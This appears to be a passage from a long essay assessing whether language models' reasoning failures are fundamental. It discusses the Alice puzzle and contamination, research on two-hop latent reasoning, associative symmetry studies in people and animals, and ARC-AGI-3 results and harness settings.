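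GPT-4o's results suggest that telling a model to think carefully is not enough. Performance improved when models were trained to work through problems at length by default. This counts against Marcus's third premise, that such failures will last, because this failure shrank a great deal within a year without explicit variables or a new kind of network.

The swings are harder to dismiss, because changing one number should not have taken o3-mini from above 90% to below 10% if longer reasoning had given these models a reliable grasp of the problem. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that reasoning models still generalise badly, and the evidence supports this for most of the models they tested. They also admit that their puzzles are not very diverse, so the evidence is strong for this family of problems but weaker for reasoning in general.

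*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tests a wider range of tasks and also finds failures, including in reasoning models such as o1 and R1. But its tasks are easy and tedious, and the models fail once they are long enough. People also make mistakes in long, tedious work. The Alice puzzle is better evidence of a difference between people and models because it is two sentences long and requires only one addition.

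The newest OpenAI model in the 2026 version of the study is o3-mini, from January 2025, and the few later models are much smaller open ones. The study therefore doesn't show whether the swings persist in GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra. Newer models probably do better on the simple versions, since scores had already risen so much by early 2025, but good results on the published puzzles would not be enough to show that the models understand them.

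### What contamination does to the later scores

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a few weeks after the puzzle. It solved the original nearly every time, and did the same with a copy that replaced Alice with Bob. The researchers then tried a version they had not yet published when the model came out, and it did badly. In this version, Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. The answer is seven, because Alice's brothers are Bob and his six brothers.

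They fine-tuned a small Llama model, which had scored near zero, on examples of the original puzzle to see whether leaked examples could cause such a pattern. The fine-tuned model did very well on most variations of the original and on the copy with Bob, but poorly on the version with both children.

This shows only that contamination could explain Claude's results. The timing makes that somewhat doubtful, since the puzzle had been public for only a few weeks and could hardly have entered training before the last stage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored close to 40% on the cousin puzzle, about twice as high as any earlier model, and without large swings. The researchers suggest that it may have seen the cousin puzzle too. They may be right, but if we attribute successes to leaks and failures to poor generalisation, no result on a published version could count in a model's favour.

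Contamination can also make a failure look worse than it is. A model that has learned "add one to the number of sisters" from the original puzzle may apply this rule to a question about brothers, where the rule gives the wrong answer. A close variant of a famous puzzle is therefore not a neutral test for a model trained on the original. But contamination can't explain every such failure, because Claude 3 Opus, which came out before the puzzle, also did badly on the version with both children.

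For a model released in late 2026, the original puzzle is close to useless as a test. A correct answer may come from memory, because the model's training data may include the puzzle or one of the many discussions of it. A better test would use unpublished relations and situations, with many sets of numbers for each, and would give the same questions to people. If a model's accuracy stayed high across all the sets of numbers, that would be good evidence that the weakness had gone. If accuracy still varied with the numbers, the failure would have persisted through two years of rapid progress, and Marcus's third premise would look stronger than it does now.

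## Joining two stored facts without writing out the steps

The models that did best on the Alice puzzle wrote out their reasoning first. Written steps also matter a great deal when a model has to join facts from memory. For example, answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" takes two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his wife. Researchers call this a two-hop question. It doesn't name Lennon, the middle entity, so a model has to identify him before it can look up his wife.

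A relation that gives only one answer for each input is a function. If p(x) is the performer of x and s(x) is the spouse of x, the answer to the question is s(p(*Imagine*)), the composition of the two. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) uses grandparents as an example, since "grandparent of" is "parent of" composed with itself. Transitive inference is the special case in which composing a relation with itself gives the same relation, as with "ancestor of". The syllogism "Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, so Socrates is mortal" has a similar structure. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a two-hop inference in which "human" is the link.

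### Two lookups in one pass

A model that first writes "The performer is John Lennon" has split the question into two easier ones. Lennon's name is now in the text it reads, so it can start looking for his wife from the first layer of the network. A model that must answer immediately has to use its earlier layers to identify Lennon, without writing his name, and its later layers to identify his wife. Researchers call this second process latent reasoning.

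The order matters because information passes through the layers in one direction. If a model stores the fact about Lennon's wife in layer 10 but doesn't identify the performer as Lennon until layer 20, it can no longer use the fact. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order. If order were the only problem, accuracy should therefore be around 50%.

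Peng and colleagues proved that a single layer cannot do both lookups reliably, even with the facts in the prompt. Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of n people and the professions of n possible mothers, then asks for the profession of John's mother. If there are also n possible professions, the second list could take any of nⁿ forms, so transmitting it takes n log₂ n bits. Until the layer has identified John's mother, any entry might be the one it needs. But a layer with H attention heads, each passing on d + 1 numbers of p bits, can transmit only H(d + 1)p bits. It must therefore make mistakes whenever

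H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

With 96 heads, d = 128 and 16-bit numbers, the left side is about 198,000 bits, so the limit is around 14,000 people. The argument doesn't apply to a model with a second layer, because that layer can start from the mother that the first layer found. The theorem therefore explains why the lookups must happen in sequence, but it doesn't show that large models, which have dozens of layers, can't do them.

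### The compositionality gap and the invented couples

In 2023 Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, counting only questions for which it knows both underlying facts. They found a significant gap in several models. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap persisted in models with up to 175 billion weights.

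When a question uses real facts, a right answer is harder to interpret than a wrong one. Many web pages mention both *Imagine* and Yoko Ono, so a model may connect the song with her directly and never use the fact that Lennon performed it. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (Evans also led the reversal work) avoided this shortcut by fine-tuning four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, on facts about invented characters.

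The experiment used 693 made-up pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with the two facts in separate documents. For 450 of the pairs, the models were also trained to answer the two-hop question, both with and without written steps. For the other 243, they were trained only on the separate facts and then tested on whether they could join them.

The models did well when they wrote out the steps, but without them their accuracy was no better than chance, even though they recalled the individual facts perfectly. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could check, the right city was about as probable as a city taken from another character's answer. The 2023 reversal experiments had produced the same pattern for names.

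The researchers then tried to make the two lookups easier. They trained the first fact of each chain into the early layers only and the second into later layers. Separately, they rewarded the model for representing the middle person internally. Neither method worked, so storing facts in the wrong order is not the main problem.

When Llama was trained on both facts in one document, it could answer some of the questions without written steps, as it could when the facts were in its prompt. But this is weak evidence of reasoning. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model trained on text mentioning Russ and Showing together learns to predict one directly from the other, without using Hay. When the researchers put facts about ten other chains between the two facts, accuracy fell back to chance, though the model still gave the right city a somewhat higher probability than a random one.

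Their last experiment is better evidence. They trained Llama on invented facts about fictional people, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked two-hop questions that combined these with facts it had already learned, such as who created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the questions correctly without written steps. It had learned only about 65% of the older facts, so this was nearly a third of the possible score. No training text could have connected Nadia with Scala's creator. Ordinary language models can therefore join two facts learned separately, but not reliably.

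### Why the second lookup fails

Balesni and colleagues could not explain why a model could combine a new fact with an old one but not with another new one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer a likely explanation. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on artificial facts. It saw every fact individually and some of them also combined in two-hop questions. The model learned to use any fact for the first lookup, but it could use a fact for the second only if that fact had appeared in the combinations.

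For a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into a word. For a two-hop question, the lower layers find the middle entity, so the upper layers have to do the second lookup. They can't look up a fact that training never required them to look up. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the first lookup succeeded. They replaced the model's internal representation of the middle entity with one taken from a different question, and after enough training, the model still gave the right answer.

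This would fit the Scala result. Ordinary text probably often refers to well-known things indirectly, which gives a model practice using facts about them for a second lookup. The fact about Hay's birthplace was new, and the models had been trained on it only in isolation.

Karmim and colleagues found a similar dependence on training examples in small GPT-2 models trained on 100,000 invented biographies. The models could recall about 97% of individual facts. When their training texts also included two-hop statements about some of the people, they correctly answered up to 76% of new two-hop questions about those people. They scored only 1 to 2% on questions about everyone else, regardless of which of nine formats the researchers used for the extra text. The researchers conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method of combining facts. This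 may be true only of small models, since the largest had 774 million weights and Llama could combine some facts without such training.

One fix is to run the information through the same layers twice, so that a fact stored once is available for both lookups. With this looped design, Zhang and colleagues' model also learned the combinations it had previously failed on. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy with a related design on artificial multi-hop tasks. If only a new design can fix the problem, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) would class it as a fundamental failure, meaning one intrinsic to the architecture.

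But changing the training text can also help. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer succeeds at two-hop reasoning when trained with identity-bridge sentences, the kind that also helped with reversal, and fails without them. These sentences bring the model's representation of an entity as an answer closer to its representation of that entity as the subject of a question. Wang and Sun blamed a similar mismatch for the reversal curse, so the two failures may have a common cause. However, *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) finds that small models trained on such sentences tend to reach the answer by a shortcut instead of going step by step, so the success may be less impressive than it looks.

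### Larger models and longer chains

In October 2026, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, published results for 15 open models with up to 2.8 trillion weights, all with written reasoning turned off. They built chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, an online database. "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" is a chain of two. They took several precautions against shortcuts:

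- They used a chain to test a model's memory only if the model could answer a question about each fact separately.
- They removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked entities that were not neighbours in the chain, since a model might know that link as a fact of its own.
- They removed chains in which one entity's name contained the name of a later one.
- For the test with facts in the prompt, they gave every entity an invented name and mixed in 16 decoy chains with the same relations.

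The DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly joined two facts from memory 37 to 64% of the time, and four or more facts at most 12% of the time. When the facts were in the prompt, the models were right on every chain of two and at least 94% of chains of three. Kimi's accuracy fell to 81% on chains of four and 29% on chains of six.

As chains get longer, accuracy from memory falls faster than it would if the error rate per join were constant. A model that made each join correctly 64% of the time would get a chain of four facts, which takes three joins, right about 26% of the time (0.64³). That is more than double the best actual score. The faster drop would occur if the models ran out of layers for further lookups, though other explanations are possible.

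The precautions probably make a large difference. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used an older set of questions without these controls. Its counts imply that Llama 3 with 8 billion weights answered 41% of the four-fact questions for which it knew every fact, far more than much larger models did in ImplicitHop. The two sets differ in other ways too, so shortcuts may not explain the whole difference. But Liu and colleagues also found that on these longer questions, the final answer often became readable in the model's internal states no later than the first middle entity, which could not happen if the model worked strictly step by step. They did not see this on two-hop questions. They suggest that the model recalls likely answers by association and then selects one.

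Even 37 to 64% may overstate how often models join facts, because two entities with no direct link in Wikidata may still appear together on a web page, and some answers are common enough to guess. But Jack Lindsey and colleagues found two-hop mechanisms alongside shortcuts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so a model may use both.

Large models have become good at short chains when the facts are in the prompt. Guo and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that models tended to guess at random when a prompt contained distracting premises, but the models in ImplicitHop coped with 16 decoy chains. Smaller models can still fail completely. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with 8 billion weights that read the birth years of three people, then read that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. When asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, no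 model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing.

The large models can still struggle with two steps when the facts are in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues also gave them a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of links. The DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models could nearly always name a direct neighbour of a given point, but they could name a point exactly two links away only 9 to 40% of the time. A random guess would be right very roughly 15% of the time. This task is harder than following a single chain because there are several paths to choose from and the model has to exclude points that are also direct neighbours.

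There is less evidence about the leading commercial models. Balesni and colleagues tested 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, on real facts and found that written steps still helped, though perhaps less in larger models. They left out reasoning models because these can't always be stopped from writing out steps. ImplicitHop covers only open models, so it doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra would do without writing out steps.

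### Must an intelligent system do this silently?

Someone who sides with Marcus can argue that a person who knows who directed *Jaws* and when he was born already knows when the film's director was born. On this view, a model that has both facts but needs to write one down to find the answer has a collection of facts and no connected picture of the world. Detkov and colleagues give the example of a model that learns who has been elected president and knows who that person is married to, but still cannot name the president's spouse.

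The newer results support this complaint. The models tested in ImplicitHop are much larger than those of 2023, yet they failed at least a third of the time to join two facts they knew. But they also sometimes succeeded, which rules out the claim that such models cannot join stored facts at all.

Making a model answer in one pass is not clearly a fair comparison with people, who use intermediate steps too. Asked when the director of *Jaws* was born, most people would probably think of Steven Spielberg first and then try to recall his birth date. They don't need to write his name down, but they do get a second round of thought, which the model is denied. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) compares written steps to the variables a program uses to store intermediate results. It cites theoretical work in which tasks with more steps than the model has layers are exponentially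 harder without written steps.

On this view, only the whole system's answer counts. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories on questions whose facts were spread over a collection of documents. When the documents contained little irrelevant material, all six got every two-step question right. On five-step questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 57.1%, and Gemini fell to 38.1% when the relevant evidence was buried among other material. These scores are rough because each is based on only 21 trials, and some errors may come from missing a document rather than failing to connect two facts.

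Still, a system that gets each step right 92% of the time will get five in a row right only about two-thirds of the time. Writing out the steps has largely solved the two-hop problem when the system can find the facts, but it has not made long chains reliable. Whether this makes these systems worse than capable people depends on how people would do on the same questions.

The reply is convincing for ordinary two-hop questions, because no common definition of AGI rules out writing down intermediate steps. But written steps, like retrieval, can help a model join two facts only after something has led it to consider both.

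## People and animals tested on the same inference

Whether a failure counts as elementary depends on how well people do on the same task. Psychologists have studied backward memory in people since the nineteenth century and later began studying it in animals.

### Lists and pairs

People do find some things harder to recall backwards. Berglund and colleagues give the example of the alphabet and cite several studies in which people recalled material less well in reverse. Such studies usually ask people to repeat a list, such as a string of digits, from last to first. This is a poor comparison with the reversal curse. The person has just heard the digits, so they are more like facts in a prompt than stored facts. The task also requires rearranging a whole sequence rather than following one link.

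Word pairs are a better comparison. People study pairs of words in a fixed order, then see one word and try to recall the other. Chartier and Fagot (2022), in *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)*, summarise such experiments from the 1950s and 1960s. People who saw the second word could recall the first, but psychologists disagreed about whether this backward link was as strong as the forward one. Asch and Ebenholtz argued in 1962 that it was, and that people did worse in reverse only when the first word was harder to bring to mind. In their experiments, the two links were equally strong once both words were equally easy to bring to mind.

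This explanation doesn't apply to language models. In Chaudhry and colleagues' test, the fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash had been trained to produce every name and still failed every reversal. People's backward recall is sometimes slower or weaker than their forward recall, but GPT-3, when tested in reverse, assigned the right name no more probability than a wrong one.

### A task that penalises reversal

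Psychologists call this ability associative symmetry. A learner shows it if, after learning to go from A to B, it can go from B to A without further training. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* gives the example of the word "door", which brings a door to mind, just as seeing a door brings the word to mind. The term describes the learner, so it doesn't imply that the relation between A and B is logically symmetric.

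The evidence for symmetry in people was long weaker than it looked. Chartier and Fagot reviewed 37 studies and found flaws in nearly all of them. The studies often showed both items on the screen together, which may teach the pair in both directions, or gave instructions that hinted that the pairs worked both ways. *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (Navarro and Wasserman, 2025) reports two experiments designed to avoid such problems.

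The researchers recruited 60 people online and showed them pictures of hard-to-name objects and colourful patterns. On each trial, people saw one picture as a cue, chose between two others, and learned whether they were right. If pattern 5 was the right answer to object 5, someone who reversed what they learned would expect object 5 to be the right answer to pattern 5, but the researchers made object 8 the right answer instead. Reversing was therefore a handicap whenever object 5 appeared as the wrong option.

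| Condition | Accuracy when the wrong option was unrelated | Accuracy when the wrong option was the reversed partner |
|---|---|---|
| Learned alongside other pairs that did reverse | 81% | 55% |
| No pairs that reversed | 71% | 54% |
| No pairs that reversed, one-second gap after the cue | 75% | 58% |

Guessing would give 50% correct answers. Of the 40 people who never saw a pair that worked both ways, 37 did worse when the reversed partner was among the choices. They had linked the pictures in both directions, or at least remembered that they belonged together, even though this made them answer correctly less often.

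This is good evidence that reversal comes naturally to people, but not that it is good reasoning. The commenter on Language Log wanted a system that can tell which sentences are reversible, but these people reversed pairs they had been told not to reverse.

### Monkeys, pigeons and sea lions

In 1982 Murray Sidman and colleagues gave a matching test to rhesus monkeys, baboons and children. They taught them to choose item B when shown item A, then tested whether they would choose A when shown B. Most of the children passed, but the monkeys and baboons performed no better than chance (Urcuioli, 2015, *A successful search for symmetry*).

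Most later attempts with animals have also failed or been inconclusive. Chartier and Fagot cite a count of 40 studies, of which 16 found no evidence of symmetry and only seven found clear evidence, two in sea lions, five in pigeons and none in primates. *Categorization does not promote symmetry in Guinea baboons (Papio papio)* (2016) reports another failure. If symmetry were a mark of general intelligence, we would expect chimpanzees to show it more readily than pigeons.

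A chimpanzee named Ai learned Arabic numerals and signs for colours and objects. *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference* (van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues, 2025) reports that she at first needed separate training in each direction between a sign and what it stood for. Similarly, a language model can learn a fact in both directions from texts that state it in both orders.

All seven successful studies gave the animals additional training. In several, pigeons also learned to match each picture to itself. Navarro and Wasserman describe Urcuioli's explanation that a pigeon may treat the same picture as two different things, depending on whether it appears first, as the cue, or second, as a choice. Matching the picture to itself would connect the two.

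Wang and Sun suspect a similar mismatch between the names a language model reads and the names it produces. The identity bridge likewise links each name to itself. The comparison is only an analogy, and the remedy is unreliable in both cases. It has not readily produced symmetry in pigeons that had to choose between two pictures, and its simplest form did not work in a real language model.

Chartier and Fagot gave 20 baboons a more sensitive test. The animals learned two pairs in one direction until they chose correctly at least 80% of the time. The researchers then reversed the order, either keeping the partners or swapping them between the pairs. If the baboons had learned nothing about the reverse direction, they should have started at 50% correct in both conditions. On the first 40 trials, they chose correctly 54.1% of the time with the original partners and 45.6% with the swapped ones.

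For the pair that each baboon had learned better, the figures were 66% and 32.5%. The difference is larger than in the overall averages, but part of it may come from a preference for one of the two pictures. Such a preference would push accuracy on the other pair in the opposite direction, and the averages imply that this happened, since they put accuracy on that pair at about 42% and 59%. Chartier and Fagot reject this explanation because neither figure differed significantly from chance. The overall averages are safer evidence because a preference cancels out in them.

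Chartier and Fagot interpret these results as evidence of a two-way link that the baboons could only partly use, while van Kerkoerle and colleagues emphasise how far performance dropped when the order changed. Both descriptions fit the data. The baboons still showed some sign of the reverse link, whereas Berglund and colleagues found none in GPT-3.

### Competence and performance

A baboon that chooses wrongly may still have learned that the link works both ways. It might be distracted, or might find it hard to stop making the choices that earned it food before. Its performance, meaning what it does under particular test conditions, would then fall short of its competence, meaning what it is able to do.

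To get around this, van Kerkoerle and colleagues measured surprise in the brain, so their subjects didn't have to make choices. In their main experiment with people, 31 participants watched a video of about three minutes on each of three days. The video paired pictures of objects with made-up spoken words, always in the same order for a given pair. The researchers then scanned the participants' brains while presenting correct and incorrect pairs in both orders. Someone who has learned only that a picture predicts a word should be surprised by an incorrect pair only when the picture comes first. If the link works both ways, they should also be surprised when the word comes first.

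In people, a wide network of brain areas responded more strongly to incorrect pairs in both orders, and the response did not differ significantly between the orders. Two macaques showed no sign of learning after the same three days. After about 960 more trials per pair, they showed surprise at incorrect pairs, but only in the learned order. A second experiment used only pictures and varied the reward. Three macaques learned the pairs within three days, but again in one direction only. In some brain areas, the difference between directions was statistically significant, which is stronger evidence of one-way learning than finding no effect in reverse.

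After the second experiment, 21 people rated how often they had seen each pair. Correct pairs in reverse order seemed almost as familiar to them as the pairs they had learned, although they had seen the reverse order far less often. The researchers describe this as a memory illusion. They also note that if A repeatedly comes before B, it is a logical fallacy to conclude from B that A is likely.

The study tested only four macaques. An effect as small as the baboons' would be easy to miss with so few animals, and the researchers acknowledge reports of spontaneous reversal in a sea lion and a beluga whale. The human adults also had a lifetime of experience with words and symbols, but that can't fully explain the difference, because an earlier study from the same laboratory found that infants four to five months old showed surprise in both orders.

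These results complicate Marcus's appeal to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who expected systematicity even in creatures without language. Infants fit that expectation, while macaques seem not to. However, the test does not measure systematicity, because a monkey might be able to represent both arrangements without inferring one from the other.

The distinction between competence and performance applies to language models too. Like the brain scans, the comparison of probabilities in the 2023 experiments could detect a link that didn't show up in the answers. It detected none, so GPT-3's failure with the invented people was probably not just one of performance. GPT-4's failure to name Tom Cruise is different, because changing the prompt sometimes produced his name. One can always suppose that a model has a hidden ability, so the supposition is useful only if it predicts when the ability will appear. The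 claim that a model can reverse facts in its prompt makes such a prediction, and experiments have confirmed it.

### What a fair comparison would require

No published study seems to have given people and language models the same facts in one order and then tested both groups in the reverse order. Berglund and colleagues left open whether people suffer from some form of the reversal curse. Comparing separate studies is risky, because they differ in how much the learners saw, what cues they had and how long they could think.

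The models had more exposure to the new facts than the people did. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, and the researchers report ten passes through the data for the smallest GPT-3, so it saw each fact 300 times. The people in the scanner study watched three short videos. However, van Kerkoerle and colleagues suggest that very long training can lead to rigid learning in the trained direction. A fair test would therefore try both few and many repetitions with each group.

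The cues also differed. Most of the tests of symmetry offered a choice or showed a complete pair, which leaves the same loophole as the multiple-choice questions about Oasis. Someone shown a word and then the wrong picture can recall the word that followed that picture in training and notice the mismatch. Recall of word pairs largely avoids this problem because the person has to produce the first word when given the second. People can do this, and it is the closest human equivalent of the 2023 test.

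Thinking time matters less than one might expect. In the scanner study, each item lasted 0.7 seconds and nobody asked a question, but people still reacted to incorrect reversed pairs, so they probably didn't need a long search. GPT-3 did have to answer at once, whereas someone trying to recall a word can search their memory, as Gemini did when it ran through one invented person after another.

It is harder to decide which part of an AI system corresponds to human memory. People may remember learning a pair and use that memory in either direction. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues suggest that the replay of past events in the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, may help, because it can run forwards or backwards. If so, the fairer comparison for a person would be a model that can retrieve its training documents, and such models do well on reversals. This is still a hypothesis, and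 replay alone can't explain why people reverse pairs so easily, because other animals also replay events in both directions.

### Should people be the standard?

In his footnote about the calculator, Marcus also writes that computers should "make optimal use of information given, regardless of human limitations". This is a sensible aim for engineers but too strict a test of human-level intelligence, because no person draws every useful conclusion from everything they have read.

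But Marcus's claim that models lack an ordinary ability has support without the calculator example. People have little trouble recalling a learned pair in reverse, though they are sometimes slower. If AGI must have the full cognitive range of the human brain, as Hassabis says, a model that lacks this ability has a real gap.

The gap may still have little effect on a system's other abilities. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues consider reversible links crucial for communication, because a speaker must go from things to words and a listener from words to things. Language models do both well without spontaneously reversing the facts they store, probably because their training texts contain so many links in both directions. An ability that people use to learn language may therefore be unnecessary for a system that learns from far more text.

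## ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's First Exam, two tests built from tasks people find easy

Two benchmarks from 2026 set people and models the same simple tasks. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a collection of small computer games that come without instructions. Humanity's First Exam, from Google DeepMind, is a collection of short questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Leading models have made odd mistakes on both. Neither benchmark requires a model to recall a stored fact backwards, and no study has yet given people and models the same facts to reverse. But the benchmarks do show how quickly some failures on simple tasks disappear and how often others still happen.

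### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 hand-designed games. A player chooses an action, sees how a two-dimensional picture changes, and chooses again. Nobody explains what the actions do or what counts as winning. Clearing one level leads to the next, which may introduce something new. The games rely only on very basic knowledge, such as the idea of an object, so a model can't win by remembering facts about the world. Models receive each picture as text.

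According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation tested about 500 members of the public before the launch, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with this baseline, so a model that finishes a level but takes too many actions loses credit.

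A score of 30% therefore does not mean that a model solved 30% of the games. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions and scored 2.04% for the whole game.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but we should still expect the average to be well below 100%, because the baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed a level. It leaves out everyone who failed, and about half of those who finished needed more actions than the median.

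### Three errors in 160 runs

In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, very poor results even against an average of 48%. ARC Prize staff examined 160 recorded runs of the two models on the public games for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. They wrote down a winning strategy for each game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' written reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common errors.

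The most frequent error was identifying what an action does without working out how it fits into the game. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and then dip it to reproduce a small target picture. Opus 4.7 had identified the action that turned the bucket by its fourth step and the one that poured paint by its sixth, but it never inferred that it should turn the bucket first so that the paint would land in the right place.

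This is a relational failure like the failure on two-hop questions, because the model had both facts and did not combine them. But a two-hop question indicates which facts to combine, while in cd82 the model had to work out that the direction of the bucket and the position of the paint were related. In that respect the game is closer to the puzzle about Alice's brother, where nothing in the question points to Alice's relationship to him.

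The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 took a game about combining keys for Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and wasted its actions on that idea. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* says a person who knows Breakout would almost never do this, which is plausible, though nobody seems to have measured it. Comparing a new game with an old one helps if their parts interact in the same way, but these two games only looked alike.

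The last error was to treat a win as confirmation of a false theory. In the game whose first level it cleared in 37 actions, Opus 4.7 believed that a click teleported its character, when the game was really about matching shapes and pushing them. The false theory worked on the first level but not on the second, and the model held on to a version of it until the end.

The two models also failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a false theory and act on it, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea and then dropped it. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi as possible explanations.

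These descriptions may be inaccurate. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the scored runs, so ARC Prize ran it again in a separate mode that prompted it to explain itself, and those explanations may not match what it did in the scored runs. A model's account of its reasoning may also differ from what determined its choice.

The Decoder expected the analysis to strengthen critics who regard language models as pattern matchers without real understanding. This was a fair reading at the time, because a critic could point to a model that correctly identified what each action did but could not work out how to play.

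### From under 1% to 62.7% in a few months

The scores rose very quickly after that. All of those below are official results.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* asked how a model that works on open mathematical problems could do so badly at games most people can beat. It also observed that extending the line on the chart would lead one to expect models to master the benchmark by the end of the year. That extrapolation turned out to be a better guide to later results than the low score.

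According to The Decoder, ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning. Opus 5 translated the games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections. It solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level.

GPT-6 Astra went further in the same direction. It kept notes in its own shorthand on where the objects were, what the controls did and which steps to take in which order. One note listed a plan to extend one mechanism, retract a second and then shorten the first. Opus 4.7 had never formed such a plan in cd82, although it knew what each action did. When Astra could also keep its private reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

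Within five months, newer models had improved enough to show that the spring results did not reflect a permanent limit. The games had seemed likely to reveal one because they are new and involve hardly any knowledge that a model could have picked up from text. The newer models may well have had more practice with games of this type, which would make the improvement less general than it looks, but they still had to work out the rules of each unpublished game by playing it.

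### What the harness lets a model remember

In September, ARC Prize published two scores for Astra, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The dispute behind this difference began in July, when OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. Language models of this kind write private reasoning before each move, but ARC Prize's harness discarded that reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

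OpenAI changed both settings. The model kept its reasoning, and when the record became too long, it continued from a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The same model played the same games both times, so the comparison is a good test of what the settings do. If the model had seen some of these games in training, that would have helped it in both runs.

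ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. Astra's scores in both harnesses depend on how much reasoning its users allow.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
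| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly matters with the Provider Adapter but matters a great deal with the Standard harness, presumably because a model that keeps losing its earlier reasoning has to do more at every move to compensate. Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize does not explain why, but one guess is that with private reasoning turned off, the model did more of its reasoning in the notes, which the harness keeps.

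ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, which makes comparisons fair, and because the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to win under these conditions. OpenAI replies that it trains its models to reuse their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in its products, so a test that removes that reasoning measures a system nobody uses.

OpenAI has the better argument about what such systems can do. Human players remember what they were thinking one move ago, and nobody would call that an unfair aid. Neither setting is specific to these games. The Standard harness is still the better choice for comparing companies, and Astra's lower score with it is somewhat informative, because the model could write down whatever it needed and still lost more than a third of its score. People would struggle too if their thoughts vanished after every move,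 but no one has tested them that way.

The settings also mean that some of what looked like poor relational reasoning in the three errors from the spring may have been poor memory. A player that has to work out the game afresh at every move will naturally keep switching between theories, as GPT-5.5 did. One that sees its earlier moves but not the reasons for them may easily take a lucky win as proof of the wrong theory. Poor memory probably doesn't explain all of it, because Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the official test, and in cd82 Opus 4.7 failed to connect two things it had learned only two steps apart.

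The choice of harness can also make a result look too good. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third setup, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find its way, another to fight and a third to predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize regards the PRO-LONG result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no such tools.

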